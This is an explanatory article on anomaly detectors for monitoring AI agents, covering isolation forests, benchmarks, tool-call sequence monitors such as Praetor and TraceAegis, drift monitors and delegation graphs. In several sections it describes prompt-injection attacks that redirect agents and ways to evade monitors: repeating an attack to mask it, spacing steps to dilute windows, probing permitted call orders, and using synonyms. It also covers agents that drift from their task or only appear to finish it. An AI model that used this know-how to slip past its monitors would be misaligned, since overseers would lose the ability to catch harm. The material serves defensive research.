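According to the MathWorks documentation, each tree's subsample is drawn without replacement, so no session appears twice in a tree. By default, *IsolationForest* in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, builds 100 trees from 256 sessions each.

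To score a session x, the detector sends it down every tree and counts the splits on the way to its final group. This count is the path length h(x), and its average over all trees is E[h(x)]. The score is

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)),

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n,

where H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, or roughly ln(i) + 0.5772. The divisor c(n) comes from computer science, where it is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree with n entries. Such a tree has the same structure as a random partition, so c(n) is an estimate of a typical session's path.

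For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.24. Sessions that take fewer splits to isolate score higher. An average path of 4 splits gives a score of 0.76, 10.24 splits gives 0.50, and 14 splits gives 0.39.

The height limit saves time, since only short paths matter for finding anomalies. It is normally 8 splits for subsamples of 256. Some sessions still share a group with others when they reach the limit, so their true path length is unknown. The algorithm in *Isolation Forests* estimates the missing part by adding c(m), where m is the number of sessions left in the group. A session that stops at 8 splits in a group of ten gets a path length of 8 + c(10), or about 11.9.

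### A few splits on sessions A to C

Suppose a subsample contains six sessions and duration is the only feature. Session A took 40 seconds, session C (the payment to the fraudster) took 42, and session B (the month-end batch) took 310. Three other ordinary sessions took 36, 38 and 45 seconds.

The first split falls somewhere between 36 and 310 seconds. The empty stretch between 45 and 310 covers 265 of those 274 seconds, so B has a 97 percent chance of ending up alone after one split. If the split falls at 171, B's path length in this tree is 1. A second split at 41 separates A and the two faster sessions from C and the 45-second session. A third at 43.5 isolates C, and another at 39 isolates A, so both have a path length of 3.

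Other trees cut elsewhere. With a single feature and no height limit, there is no need to simulate them, because Szalai and Horváth give an exact formula, first proved in earlier work, for the average over infinitely many trees:

E[h(x)] = Σ d_k / ℓ_k.

The sum runs over the gaps between neighbouring values, where d_k is the width of a gap and ℓ_k is the distance from x to the gap's far end. Each term is the probability that a split in that gap lies on x's path. For B, the wide gap next to it contributes 265/265 = 1. The four narrow gaps among the ordinary sessions are far from B, so they contribute only 0.03 in total.

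| Session | Duration (seconds) | Average path | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B: month-end batch | 310 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary | 45 | 2.91 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 36 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| C: wrong account | 42 | 3.82 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | 38 | 3.90 | 0.39 |
| A: ordinary run | 40 | 4.08 | 0.38 |

The fraud ranks fourth, behind two harmless sessions that were merely a little slow or a little quick.

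Suppose we add a second column that counts payments to an account that is new for the vendor. C has a one in this column and the others have a zero, so any split on it isolates C at once. If the two columns are equally likely to be picked, C's average path falls from 3.82 to about 1.8 and its score rises to 0.64, second only to B. This works because C is in the subsample. The trees cannot split on a column that is constant in the training data, which is also why a first call to a new tool can leave the score unchanged.

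### The contamination setting

The forest ranks sessions, but someone still has to choose the threshold τ. Many software libraries have a setting called contamination, where the user enters the expected share of anomalies. The library then places τ so that this share of the training sessions lies above it.

The contamination setting is the user's guess at the share of sessions that are anomalous. At 500 sessions a day, the invoice agent produces 10,000 sessions in twenty days. With contamination at 1 percent, the detector flags 100 of them. If all 10,000 are harmless, all 100 flags are false alarms. If 300 are harmful, the detector misses at least 200. In effect, the setting determines how many of these sessions reviewers have to check. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold when reviewers have little time, but the number of alarms is not evidence of how many sessions were harmful.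 The threshold stays the same for new sessions, so the share flagged can drift.

The Python library scikit-learn also has an "auto" option, which sets the threshold at 0.5. This flags every session whose average path is shorter than c(n). In the example with duration alone, it flags only the harmless batch, although the ordinary 45-second session comes within 0.002 of the threshold. Since the splits are random, a second forest built from the same sessions gives slightly different scores, and one forest may flag a session near the threshold when the other does not. Szalai and Horváth propose a detector that replaces most of the random choices with geometric distances between sessions. On standard test data it was about as accurate as an isolation forest, and a version for large datasets varied much less from one random seed to the next.

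### Masking and dilution

The method assumes that anomalies are few and different from the rest. When there are many similar anomalies, they make each other harder to detect, which is called masking. Suppose four more sessions, lasting 306, 308, 312 and 314 seconds, join the six in the example. One split still separates the long sessions from the short ones, but separating B from the other long sessions now takes about three more. B's average path length rises from 1.03 to 4.02, and its score drops from 0.78 to 0.49. Session A, one of the short sessions, now has almost the same score, 0.48.

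The opposite error, swamping, is mistaking regular points for anomalies. According to *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025), subsampling reduces both problems. If the five long sessions are the only ones among 1,000, a tree built from 256 sessions that include B contains on average one of the other four. B's path length in such a tree is closer to two than to four. Subsampling helps less as the cluster grows. If the cluster makes up a fifth of all sessions, each tree still contains about fifty of its members.

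A fraudster can therefore make a trick look more normal by repeating it, at least to a detector that trains on the affected sessions. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) reports that an isolation forest can find clustered outliers more easily if it does not pick features and split values uniformly at random. Switching to another kind of detector may not help, though. Ting, Tan and Liu (2009), in *Mass*, present evidence that rankings by distance and by density also fail to order clustered anomalies accurately.

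Irrelevant features are a second weakness. Each split uses a random column, so columns unrelated to the harm use up splits that could have exposed it. *SDCOR* (2020) warns that a wrong choice of attribute near the top of a tree becomes more likely to mislead the result as the number of dimensions grows. If only one of seven columns sets session C apart, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the first four splits on its path uses that column. With 396 columns, the chance falls to 1 percent, and C looks ordinary in almost every tree.

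*PIDForest* also addresses this with a variant of the method, which was resilient to noise and irrelevant attributes in its tests and came first on six of twelve real-world benchmark datasets. For the invoice agent, it is probably easier to leave out columns that nobody can connect to a plausible kind of harm. But choosing those columns requires some idea of the harm in advance, which anomaly detection was meant to make unnecessary.

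### Other measures of distance from normal

Other detectors use the same rows of numbers but measure strangeness differently, so they can disagree about which session is the strangest.

A nearest-neighbour detector scores a session by its distance to the k-th most similar one. Its alarms are easy to explain because it can show the neighbours. Its weakness is that it applies the same scale of distance everywhere. Suppose single-invoice sessions take 38 to 45 seconds and lie about a second apart, while month-end batches take 200, 260, 320 and 380 seconds. A 75-second session is 30 seconds from its nearest neighbour, but each batch is 60 seconds from its own, so with k = 1 every batch scores as more anomalous than the 75-second session.

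The local outlier factor corrects for this by measuring how isolated a session is relative to its neighbours. The neighbours of the 75-second session are a second apart and it is 30 seconds away from them, so its factor is about 30. Each batch is about as isolated as its neighbours, so its factor is close to 1. This detector would flag the 75-second session but not the batches.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training sessions, much as SVDD does. The boundary can curve and can enclose separate regions, such as one for single invoices and one for batches. As with contamination, the user has to guess in advance what share of the training sessions may lie outside the boundary.

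An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reproduce the row. Training on normal sessions teaches it their regularities, and a large reconstruction error means that a session breaks them. If the invoice agent always posts one ledger entry per payment, an autoencoder can learn this relation and flag a session with three payments and two ledger entries, even though both numbers are common by themselves. An isolation forest handles such relations less well because it splits one column at a time.

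Choosing the width of an autoencoder's middle layer takes some trial and error. In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) built an autoencoder for rows of 18 features. With a middle layer of 4 numbers, it reproduced even harmless rows so badly that the threshold became useless. With 16, it reproduced the attacks well too, so they settled on 8. They needed known attacks to discover that 16 was too many, so choosing the width required some labels.

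### MAADBench

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far of how well these detectors work on real agents, with 25 methods tested on traces from teams of agents.

The agents' task is an escape room, which software generates along with the solution. Each room has one to four puzzles. In a typical puzzle, one agent picks the real clue from among fakes, and a second solves the maths or coding problem in it. The first agent then finds the right instrument, such as a thermometer that reads 88 degrees, and a third adds the reading to the second agent's answer. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock another, so a planning agent has to choose the order. Because the software has the right answer to each step, it can label every action as right or wrong without human help.

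Ma and colleagues ran five language models in each of 200 rooms, with and without conversion tools, and ran four of the models at three randomness settings. This gave 5,200 traces. To test detectors, they used only the runs at the least random setting, which contain 17,180 labelled actions, 19.68 percent of them wrong. They count every wrong action as an anomaly, whether or not it looks unusual, so the benchmark effectively measures how well unusual behaviour indicates failure.

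The table gives results for some of the detectors. The last column averages seven AUROCs, one for each kind of action, such as picking a clue or calling a tool.

| Detector | Training data | AUROC, all actions | AUROC within one kind of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scoring | None | 0.494 | |
| Local outlier factor | Unlabelled | 0.378 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | Unlabelled | 0.488 | 0.55 |
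| Isolation forest | Unlabelled | 0.543 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder | Normal only | 0.511 | 0.59 |
| One-class SVM | Normal only | 0.600 | 0.61 |
| DOMINANT | Normal only | 0.702 | 0.45 |
| DeepSAD | Normal, a few labelled anomalies | 0.803 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | Fully labelled | 0.878 | 0.78 |

The isolation forest is barely better than chance. DOMINANT, an autoencoder for graphs of agents and their messages, has the best overall score of the detectors without labelled anomalies, but it does slightly worse than chance among actions of the same kind (last column). A detector can get a good overall score just by recognising the kind of action, because some kinds fail far more often than others. The agents got the final reading wrong in 43 percent of cases but misjudged whether a puzzle was solved in only 0.5 percent. The local outlier factor scores far below chance overall and a little above it among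 actions of the same kind. The averages in the last column are rough, since some kinds of action have very few failures, but they suggest that none of the detectors without labelled anomalies scores much above 0.6 within a kind.

These detectors often had more trouble finding errors that caused the agents to fail a puzzle than errors in puzzles that the agents solved anyway. Serious errors therefore do not always look more unusual than minor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that a fatal error can look plausible at the step where it occurs.

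Results also depended on which language model ran the agents. Claude Opus 4.8 got 89 percent of its actions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 68 percent, and they failed in different places. DeepSeek-R1 picked the right clue only 46 percent of the time, while each of the other models did so at least 97 percent of the time. Detectors generally did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces and worse on those of the two GPT models. Scores varied most for detectors that are themselves language models. The AUROC of one of these, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with a few examples in its prompt, varied by nearly 0.38 depending on which model produced the traces. Scores varied considerably less for detectors trained on labelled anomalies.

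### Reasons for the isolation forest's low score

An AUROC of 0.543 looks damning, but several features of the test might account for it without reflecting on the method.

The most important is that the detectors had to find slips in arithmetic, misread instruments and poor choices of order, rather than attacks. An agent that adds two numbers incorrectly takes about as long and writes about as many words as one that adds them correctly. So the second premise of the argument for anomaly monitoring, that harm changes the recorded features, may be false here. Ma and colleagues also gave complete traces to four versions of Gemma 4 without any examples, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.60. They could read the text and still did no better than the isolation forest, so the errors are evidently hard to notice, and the forest's own weaknesses explain only part of its poor results. An attack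 that adds calls, as in session D, might be much easier to find.

The share of wrong actions is another possible reason for the poor result, since the method assumes that anomalies are few. At 19.68 percent, a subsample of 256 contains about 50 wrong actions. Suppose that all 50 form one tight cluster and that a single split separates it from the rest. The average path length is then about 1 + c(50) = 8.0 for the wrong actions and 1 + c(206) = 10.8 for the others, which gives scores of 0.58 and 0.48. A lone outlier isolated by one split would score 0.93. Masking therefore narrows the gap a great deal, but the wrong actions would still rank higher on average.

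The high share of anomalies cannot be the main reason for the poor results. The one-class detectors trained only on correct actions, which rules out masking in their training data, but the autoencoder still scored only 0.511 and the one-class SVM 0.600.

Ma and colleagues describe each action by its telemetry and an embedding. The telemetry consists of the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of model call duration, input tokens and output tokens, which makes 12 columns. The embedding adds 384, so telemetry makes up 3 percent of the total. If an isolation forest picks columns uniformly, 78 percent of paths with eight splits never use a telemetry column. The embedding therefore probably obscures whatever signal the durations and token counts carry. This is an inference from the list of features, as Ma and colleagues do not report a run with telemetry alone. Such a run might also show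 that the 12 columns contain no useful signal.

The embedding is also imprecise, because it represents everything the agents have written up to and including the current action, which may be a small part of that text. XGBoost takes the same 396 columns as input, but it uses labels to learn which ones are useful.

XGBoost's 0.878 probably overstates how well supervised detection works. Ma and colleagues split the data at random by action, which can inflate the score in the same way as Zavrak's random split. Two consecutive actions in a run have nearly the same accumulated text, and one error often leads to the next, so a classifier trained on one wrong action can predict that its neighbour in the test set is also wrong. On new rooms, the gap between XGBoost and the isolation forest might be smaller.

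MAADBench is good evidence against using an isolation forest on generic features to find reasoning errors, but it is much less relevant to detecting attacks.

### Floods of traffic and tampered interfaces

Isolation forests have done far better where harm stands out clearly in the data. Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, used one to detect distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a network with traffic. It used 80 features of the traffic in each time window, such as packet counts and the gaps between packets, and reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.965. An earlier system, also from Ericsson, gave an isolation forest only the packet count. That forest was right 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 96.1 percent for a simpler statistical method. The two studies used different data,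 so the added features may not explain the whole improvement. A flood is also easy for this kind of detector to catch, because it changes many of the features at once.

AegisUI is closer to agents. Some agents generate their users' screens by sending a structured description of buttons, forms and data fields for other software to display. A formally valid description can still deceive, for example with a button that reads "View invoice" but deletes the user's account. Uddin and Hajira generated 3,000 harmless descriptions and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering harmless ones in five ways. They computed 18 features for each description, including the number of components, the depth of nesting and the number of sensitive words such as "password". They trained the detectors on 80 percent of the descriptions and tested them on the other 800, of which 200 were malicious.

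| Detector | Training data | Attacks flagged (of 200) | False alarms (of 600) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation forest | Unlabelled | 87 | 28 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless only | 147 | 39 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | Fully labelled | 148 | 3 | 0.952 |

(The 28 false alarms follow from the isolation forest's reported precision of 0.757.)

A quarter of the training data was malicious, a larger share than in MAADBench, yet the isolation forest reached an AUROC of 0.822. This is further evidence that the share of anomalies did not cause its weaker result on MAADBench. The features are a more likely reason for the difference. Uddin and Hajira used only 18, and they designed some of them with their own attacks in mind. For example, one feature counts harmless-sounding labels on buttons with dangerous actions, which one of the five attacks produces. A company that doesn't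 know how an attacker will proceed can't tailor its features so closely, so 0.822 is probably optimistic for real use. Uddin and Hajira describe their results as a controlled baseline, since all the data is synthetic and they did not test attackers who try to evade the detector.

The isolation forest missed more than half of the attacks, though its AUROC is only 0.04 below the autoencoder's. The choice of threshold may partly explain this. Uddin and Hajira left the isolation forest on scikit-learn's "auto" setting, but they set the autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of its errors on harmless training data. With a lower threshold, the isolation forest would have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. The autoencoder's threshold has a clear meaning, since about 5 percent of harmless cases should exceed it as long as new data resembles the training data. In the test, 6.5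 percent did. However, someone must first remove the attacks from the training data.

Labels helped mainly by reducing false alarms from 39 to 3, as the random forest caught only one more attack than the autoencoder. It caught every description with abnormally deep nesting and large numbers of filler components. Its misses were mostly attacks that altered one or two components of an otherwise normal screen. One mislabelled button among twenty components gives a mismatch score of only 0.05, because the feature divides the number of mismatches by the number of components. Uddin and Hajira conclude that a detector would have a better chance if it examined components one at a time.

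## Detectors that read the order of tool calls

A detector that examines calls one at a time misses collective anomalies. If the invoice agent makes its forty vendor lookups and then emails the results to a stranger, it leaks data without using a forbidden tool.

Security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. A Unix program makes system calls to ask the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. An attack on the program may consist entirely of such ordinary requests. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues profiled programs by the short sequences of system calls they make. In *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (2026), Dang credits them with first showing that these sequences characterise a process's normal behaviour and that deviations indicate exploitation.

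The simplest version of the method slides a window over normal runs and stores every sequence that appears in it. If a normal run is open, read, write, close and the window is three calls long, the monitor stores open–read–write and read–write–close. A detector that only counts calls would find nothing unusual in a run of open, write, read, close, because the counts are the same, but neither of that run's three-call sequences is in the store.

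The same idea applies to tool calls. Dang describes a customer-service agent that normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. An attacker's hidden instruction makes it skip the summary and email the attacker. The agent is allowed to use all three tools and the email is valid, but the agent has not gone straight from reading a ticket to sending an email before.

### Scoring a step by its surprise

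A store of known sequences can only say whether a sequence has occurred before. A transition model also estimates how likely each step was. It counts which calls followed which in past sessions and turns the counts into probabilities. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use the estimate

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + α) / (Σ C(q, a′) + α|A|),

where C(q, a) is the number of times call a followed call q, the sum runs over all calls a′, and |A| is the number of different calls. The constant α, which they set to 1, keeps transitions that have never occurred from getting a probability of zero. The surprise of a step, in bits, is

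−log₂ P(a | q).

A step with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have surprises of 0.15, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, or about 0.63 in total. A step with probability 0.001 adds about 10 bits.

Session D, in which the agent exports the vendor list after paying an invoice, contains such a step. Suppose that 1,000 past sessions all ended after the confirmation email and that the model counts the end of a session as a step. There are then ten possible steps: the eight familiar tools, `export_vendors` and the end. The export has a probability of 1/1,010 after the email, so it scores about 10 bits. With 10,000 past sessions it would score 13.3 bits, so the score of a new transition depends partly on how much data the model has.

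A list of known tools would also catch session D. Order helps if the agent legitimately exports the vendor list every quarter at the start of an audit task. The tool is then familiar, but calling it after a payment confirmation is still rare. Session C, the payment to a fraudster's account, gets the same score as session A, so order doesn't help detect it.

Agents' calls are fairly predictable. Across five sets of traces, Cho and colleagues found an average surprise of 2.44 bits per step when the model used only the frequency of each activity, and 0.93 bits when it also used the previous activity. But the share of a run's steps that followed known transitions predicted task failure no better than chance.

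Cho and colleagues did better with a classifier trained on labelled runs. Its features included message lengths and error rates as well as average and maximum surprise. It reached an AUROC of 0.894 on the safety labels of ATBench, compared with 0.784 for Zavrak's best classifier, though the two tests split the data differently. It is unclear how much of this comes from order. On traces of a coding agent, features from the transition model scored 0.813 and other features of the sequence scored 0.793 with the same kind of classifier.

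### Dilution in long sessions

To judge a whole session, a detector has to combine the surprises of its steps. The average is a poor choice for long sessions because it can hide the one step worth investigating. If 99 steps have 0.2 bits of surprise each and one has 10, that one step raises the average only from 0.2 to about 0.3 bits.

The table compares the average with three alternatives. The last column gives the highest average over any ten consecutive steps.

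| Session | Average | Maximum | Sum | Sliding window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ordinary steps | 0.20 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.20 |
| 99 ordinary steps, one of 10 bits | 0.30 | 10.0 | 29.8 | 1.18 |
| 95 ordinary steps, five of 3 bits in a row | 0.34 | 3.0 | 34.0 | 1.60 |
| 150 ordinary steps | 0.20 | 0.2 | 30.0 | 0.20 |

The maximum is best at finding a single strange step, but it ignores the rest of the session. It is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a long session. If one harmless step in a hundred exceeds the threshold, a session of 8 steps has an 8 percent chance of a false alarm and a session of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance. The sum picks up many small deviations, but it also grows with session length, so 150 ordinary steps score higher than 100 steps that include the 10-bit one. The sum would also flag the month-end batch in session B.

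The sliding window detects both a single strange step and a cluster of mildly strange ones, but someone has to choose its length. If an attacker places the five 3-bit steps twenty calls apart, each window contains only one of them and the score falls from 1.60 to 0.48. The detector in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses a 20-event window to compute how often the agent used each tool, how much the parameters varied and how the calls were spaced in time.

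Another approach estimates how far an attack has progressed. ChainWatch, described briefly in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), fits a hidden Markov model to sequences of tool calls. The monitor cannot observe which of six stages an attack has reached, so the model infers the stage from the calls. Early evidence can then still affect the estimate after many ordinary calls.

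### Many routes to the same result

An agent can often complete a task in several ways, so rare sequences of tool calls are common in harmless sessions. Suppose a task needs six independent lookups, which the agent can make in 720 different orders. If all orders are equally likely, about half of them will not occur in 500 past sessions, so about half of new harmless sessions will follow an order that the monitor has no record of.

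A transition model handles this better because it needs much less data. Six lookups form only 30 ordered pairs, and each pair occurs about 83 times in the 500 sessions. Longer contexts bring the problem back, because there are 360 possible sequences of four lookups and each occurs only about four times.

TraceAegis, a detector by Liu and colleagues, avoids the problem by ignoring the order of tools at the same level, such as those for individual medical departments. It splits a session that visits two departments into two units, each running from the symptoms to one department, and checks them separately. A language model condenses similar units into rules, for example that knee pain and arm pain lead to orthopaedics.

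Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a medical triage agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order, and half had a familiar order with the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis reached F1 scores of 0.965 for triage and 0.932 for purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The triage scores imply about 10 false alarms among 300 normal test traces. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis's F1 scores fell to 0.814 and 0.739.

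The levels contributed more than the content rules. Without the levels, F1 for triage fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the language model merged several medical workflows into one muddled rule. Without the content rules, F1 fell to 0.908.

TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 altered sequences in a red-team exercise at a technology company. In one attack, a payload in a public repository made an agent write its report before running the code to check its findings. The exercise measured only recall, not how many false alarms the company would have to read.

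TraceAegis is designed so that new data can add relations between tools to its profile but never remove them. A single attack in the training data could therefore make TraceAegis accept the same sequence of tool calls from then on.

### Praetor's automaton

Praetor, Dang's system, is stricter because it blocks any call that does not fit its profile. It stores the profile as an automaton, a map of states and permitted moves between them. Each state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it. For a customer-service agent with 15 tools, Dang built the map from 400 traces that he had verified as harmless and kept another 100 such traces to measure false positives. On average, the map allows only 1.8 of the 15 tools as the next call.

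Praetor also checks the parameters of each move. Numbers must be within the observed range, widened by 5 percent. A text's embedding must be close enough to the average embedding of past texts, and values from a fixed set, such as categories, must exactly match a past value. Dang added exact matching for sensitive parameters such as file paths, because attackers could use synonyms to get past the embedding check.

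Dang took attacks from the Agent Security Bench, a standard collection, and made 1,000 attempts at each of five kinds in each of five settings. In the three settings with structured workflows, 79.0 percent of attacks succeeded without a firewall. Aegis, a firewall that examines each call separately, reduced this to 12.8 percent, and Praetor reduced it to 2.2 percent. None of the 3,000 attempts to steal data in several steps got past Praetor, while 35 percent got past Aegis.

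A simple list of previously used tools would have achieved some of this success. In the customer-service setting, 42 percent of the multi-step attempts failed because they called a tool the agent had never used, and the other 58 percent failed because of the order of the calls. In a setting with 45 tools, order accounted for 85 percent.

Dang also varied the number of previous calls in each state, using attacks that open with three harmless calls. All of these attacks succeeded with one previous call, 45 percent succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Longer contexts also made Praetor block more legitimate work, causing 2.0 percent of harmless tasks to fail with three previous calls and 7.1 percent with five. Three may suit these attacks especially well because their harmless opening is also three calls long. Cho and colleagues found no gain from a longer context when predicting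 ordinary task failures, and their average AUROC fell slightly when they added a second previous call.

An attacker who can probe the monitor can learn which orders of tool calls it permits. With 100 queries, a simulated attacker recovered 88 percent of the moves that Praetor allowed. But only 1.2 percent of its attacks succeeded, because the parameter checks stopped almost all the rest. Dang concludes that these checks, and exact matching in particular, are the final line of defence.

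The same holds for session C. If Praetor matches account numbers exactly, it will block the payment to the fraudster, whose account has never appeared before, but it will also block the first payment to every new vendor until someone approves it. Since it stores known accounts without linking them to vendors, it would allow a payment for one vendor's invoice to go to another vendor's account. TraceAegis could in principle learn which account belongs to which vendor, because its rules connect values from earlier calls with later actions.

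Praetor suits agents with narrow jobs. Attacks succeeded more often against broader agents, at 8.6 percent for a travel planner and 12.6 percent for a research agent with 64 tools. Agents like these call tools in many different orders, so the map has to allow more transitions between tools.

### Trajectory Guard and TrajAD

Neural networks can learn regularities in sequences without an explicit map. Trajectory Guard (Advani, 2026) is a recurrent autoencoder that turns each step into an embedding, reads the embeddings in order and compresses the session into 128 numbers, from which it tries to reconstruct the steps. A second part of the network compresses the task's text in a similar way. Training pulls each session's numbers towards those of its own task and away from those of other tasks. A high anomaly score can therefore mean that the steps do not fit together or that they do not fit the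 task.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal trajectories from two public collections. To set the alarm threshold, he had GPT-5 create anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal trajectories. For example, a customer asks a telecoms agent about roaming charges and a new phone, and the altered trajectory adds a check for scheduled maintenance on a phone mast.

On 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 synthetic anomalies, Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.92. Simpler detectors that averaged the embeddings of all steps scored much lower: 0.53 for an isolation forest, 0.55 for a one-class SVM and 0.69 for an autoencoder that ignores order. Flagging every trajectory would score about 0.63, which is higher than the isolation forest and the SVM. Advani attributes the simpler detectors' low scores to averaging, which dilutes the signs of an anomaly. Trajectory Guard has a milder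 version of this problem because it compresses every trajectory into 128 numbers, regardless of length. Its F1 was 0.96 for trajectories of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 for those with more than 10.

Advani also ran Trajectory Guard on attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, where it flagged 86 percent, and on 184 failure logs from teams of agents, where it flagged 92 percent. Neither test included normal sessions. A detector that flags everything would score 100 percent on both, so these figures are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate on the same kinds of session.

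In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to detect anomalous trajectories and identify the step where each first went wrong. An agent could then retry from the step before the error instead of repeating the whole task.

This requires a label for every trajectory and the position of every error. To get these with little effort, TrajAD alters one step of a correct trajectory and has another language model write the rest. The anomalies include errors in reasoning or tool use, needless detours and loops, and failures to stop when the task is finished or impossible. The dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half of them anomalous. Human reviewers agreed with the labelled error position in 94.5 percent of a sample of 500.

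On the tenth of the data held out for testing, TrajAD reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous trajectories) of 0.818, compared with 0.704 for Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning. It identified the right step and described the error recognisably in 54 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the untuned model. Detection also worked in a domain absent from training, with a macro-F1 of 0.831, but TrajAD located errors there in only 38 percent of cases. The comparison covers only general-purpose models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it does not support the team's claim that such models fail regardless of scale.

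| Detector | Training data | Labels needed | Test | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TraceAegis | Past traces of one agent | Traces known to be normal | 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents | F1 of 0.965 and 0.932 |
| Praetor | 400 traces of one agent | Traces known to be normal | 1,000 attempts per kind of attack and setting | 2.2 percent of attacks succeed in structured workflows |
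| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 trajectories on many tasks | Normal trajectories, synthetic anomalies for the threshold | 1,000 normal, 836 synthetic anomalies | F1 of 0.92 |
| TrajAD | About 57,000 trajectories, half anomalous | Verdict and faulty step for each | About 6,300 trajectories | Macro-F1 of 0.818, error located in 54 percent of cases |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was tested on different anomalies. Only Praetor was tested against an attacker who adapts to the detector. TrajAD was tested on mistakes and wasted effort, so its score doesn't show that it can detect attacks. TraceAegis or Praetor would suit the invoice agent better, since both learn the routine of a particular agent and the invoice agent repeats a few tasks.

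### Sessions in which no step looks suspicious

All of these detectors have difficulty catching an agent that drifts from its task in small, plausible steps. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to check one vendor's bank details. The agent checks them, then opens the vendor's contracts for context and reads the contracts of similar vendors for comparison. Each step makes sense after the previous one, but the clerk asked only for the first.

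In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) first tested whether measurements of single steps can reveal such drift. They tried nine measures with three language models on trajectories in which an agent uses only legitimate tools to pursue an attacker's goal, such as stealing data or deleting logs. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.735, and the models' uncertainty about the next words performed close to chance.

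Language models then scored each trajectory on whether the agent had stayed within its role, pursued the user's goal and relied on proper evidence. With these scores, the AUROC on the same trajectories rose to between 0.974 and 0.989. The improvement comes from comparing the steps with what the user asked for, which a model of tool order doesn't do.

Their monitor, RGE, makes this comparison after every step. A language model first lists what the task requires, and then describes how each step relates to that list. Fixed formulas turn the descriptions into a deviation u_t and add it to a running total,

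s_t = γ s_{t−1} + u_t,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old deviations fade. With γ = 0.9, for example, a steady deviation of 0.2 per step builds up towards 2, while a single deviation of 0.2 soon disappears. Unlike a plain sum, the total does not keep growing just because a session is long. RGE combines it with a limit on single steps and a moving average of recent deviations.

For the main test, He and colleagues built 248 trajectories from tasks in desktop use, financial analysis and clinical records. Of these, 80 were harmless and 81 drifted from the task. In the remaining 87, the agent appeared to stay on task but left required work undone, relied on weak evidence or continued after it had finished. When run with either of two larger language models, RGE reached an F1 above 0.93 on drift in every domain and left at least 95.8 percent of harmless trajectories unflagged.

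Existing monitors did badly on the 87 trajectories that only appeared to stay on task. R-Judge, which uses a language model to assess safety, had an F1 near zero whether it read one step or three. AgentAuditor read the complete record and did no better. MAS-Shield, a defence for teams of agents, caught many of these cases but also flagged 96.6 percent of harmless trajectories. None of these monitors was built to check whether an agent is still doing its assigned task, and He and colleagues ran them with their default protocols, so different instructions might have improved the results.

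The test also favours RGE, because He and colleagues defined the types of drift by role, goal and evidence, the same criteria that RGE measures. The trajectories are short for a study of long sessions. They average 7.9 steps, about as many as the invoice agent needs for one invoice. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether small deviations in harmless work would accumulate into false alarms over hundreds of steps.

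RGE was unreliable on trajectories that only appeared to stay on task. Its F1 ranged from 0 to 0.984 across domains and language models, with a median of 0.182. It did best on desktop tasks, where a changed setting or a saved file shows that the work is done and any further action stands out. In financial analysis and clinical queries, the agent mostly reads, and rereading a document can be either careful checking or a sign that it has drifted off task. For the invoice agent, a search through unrelated contracts would stand out after the payment, which clearly marks the end of the main task, but before the payment it could look like careful checking.

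## Delegation between agents

A monitor that tracks each agent separately can miss anomalies in how agents delegate to one another. Each agent may behave as it always has while a task passes between them along a new route. To detect this, a monitor needs a record of what each agent handed over and to which other agent.

### The delegation graph

A delegation graph has a node for each agent and an edge for each handover. Each edge records the text of the task, the permissions granted with it and the time of the handover. Some monitors also add an edge for every message, including replies. Software can compute features from this graph.

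| Feature | How to compute it | Possible trouble | Harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | Longest chain of handovers from the user's request | Endless delegation | A large task |
| Subagents | Number of agents that the task reaches | Runaway copying of work | A month-end batch |
| New edges | Pairs of agents with no handover in the baseline | A hijacked agent recruits another | A newly installed agent |
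| Cycles | Chains that return to an earlier agent | Agents pass a task back and forth | A request for a correction |
| Repeated handovers | The same task crossing the same edge again | A subtask that never succeeds | A retry after a timeout |
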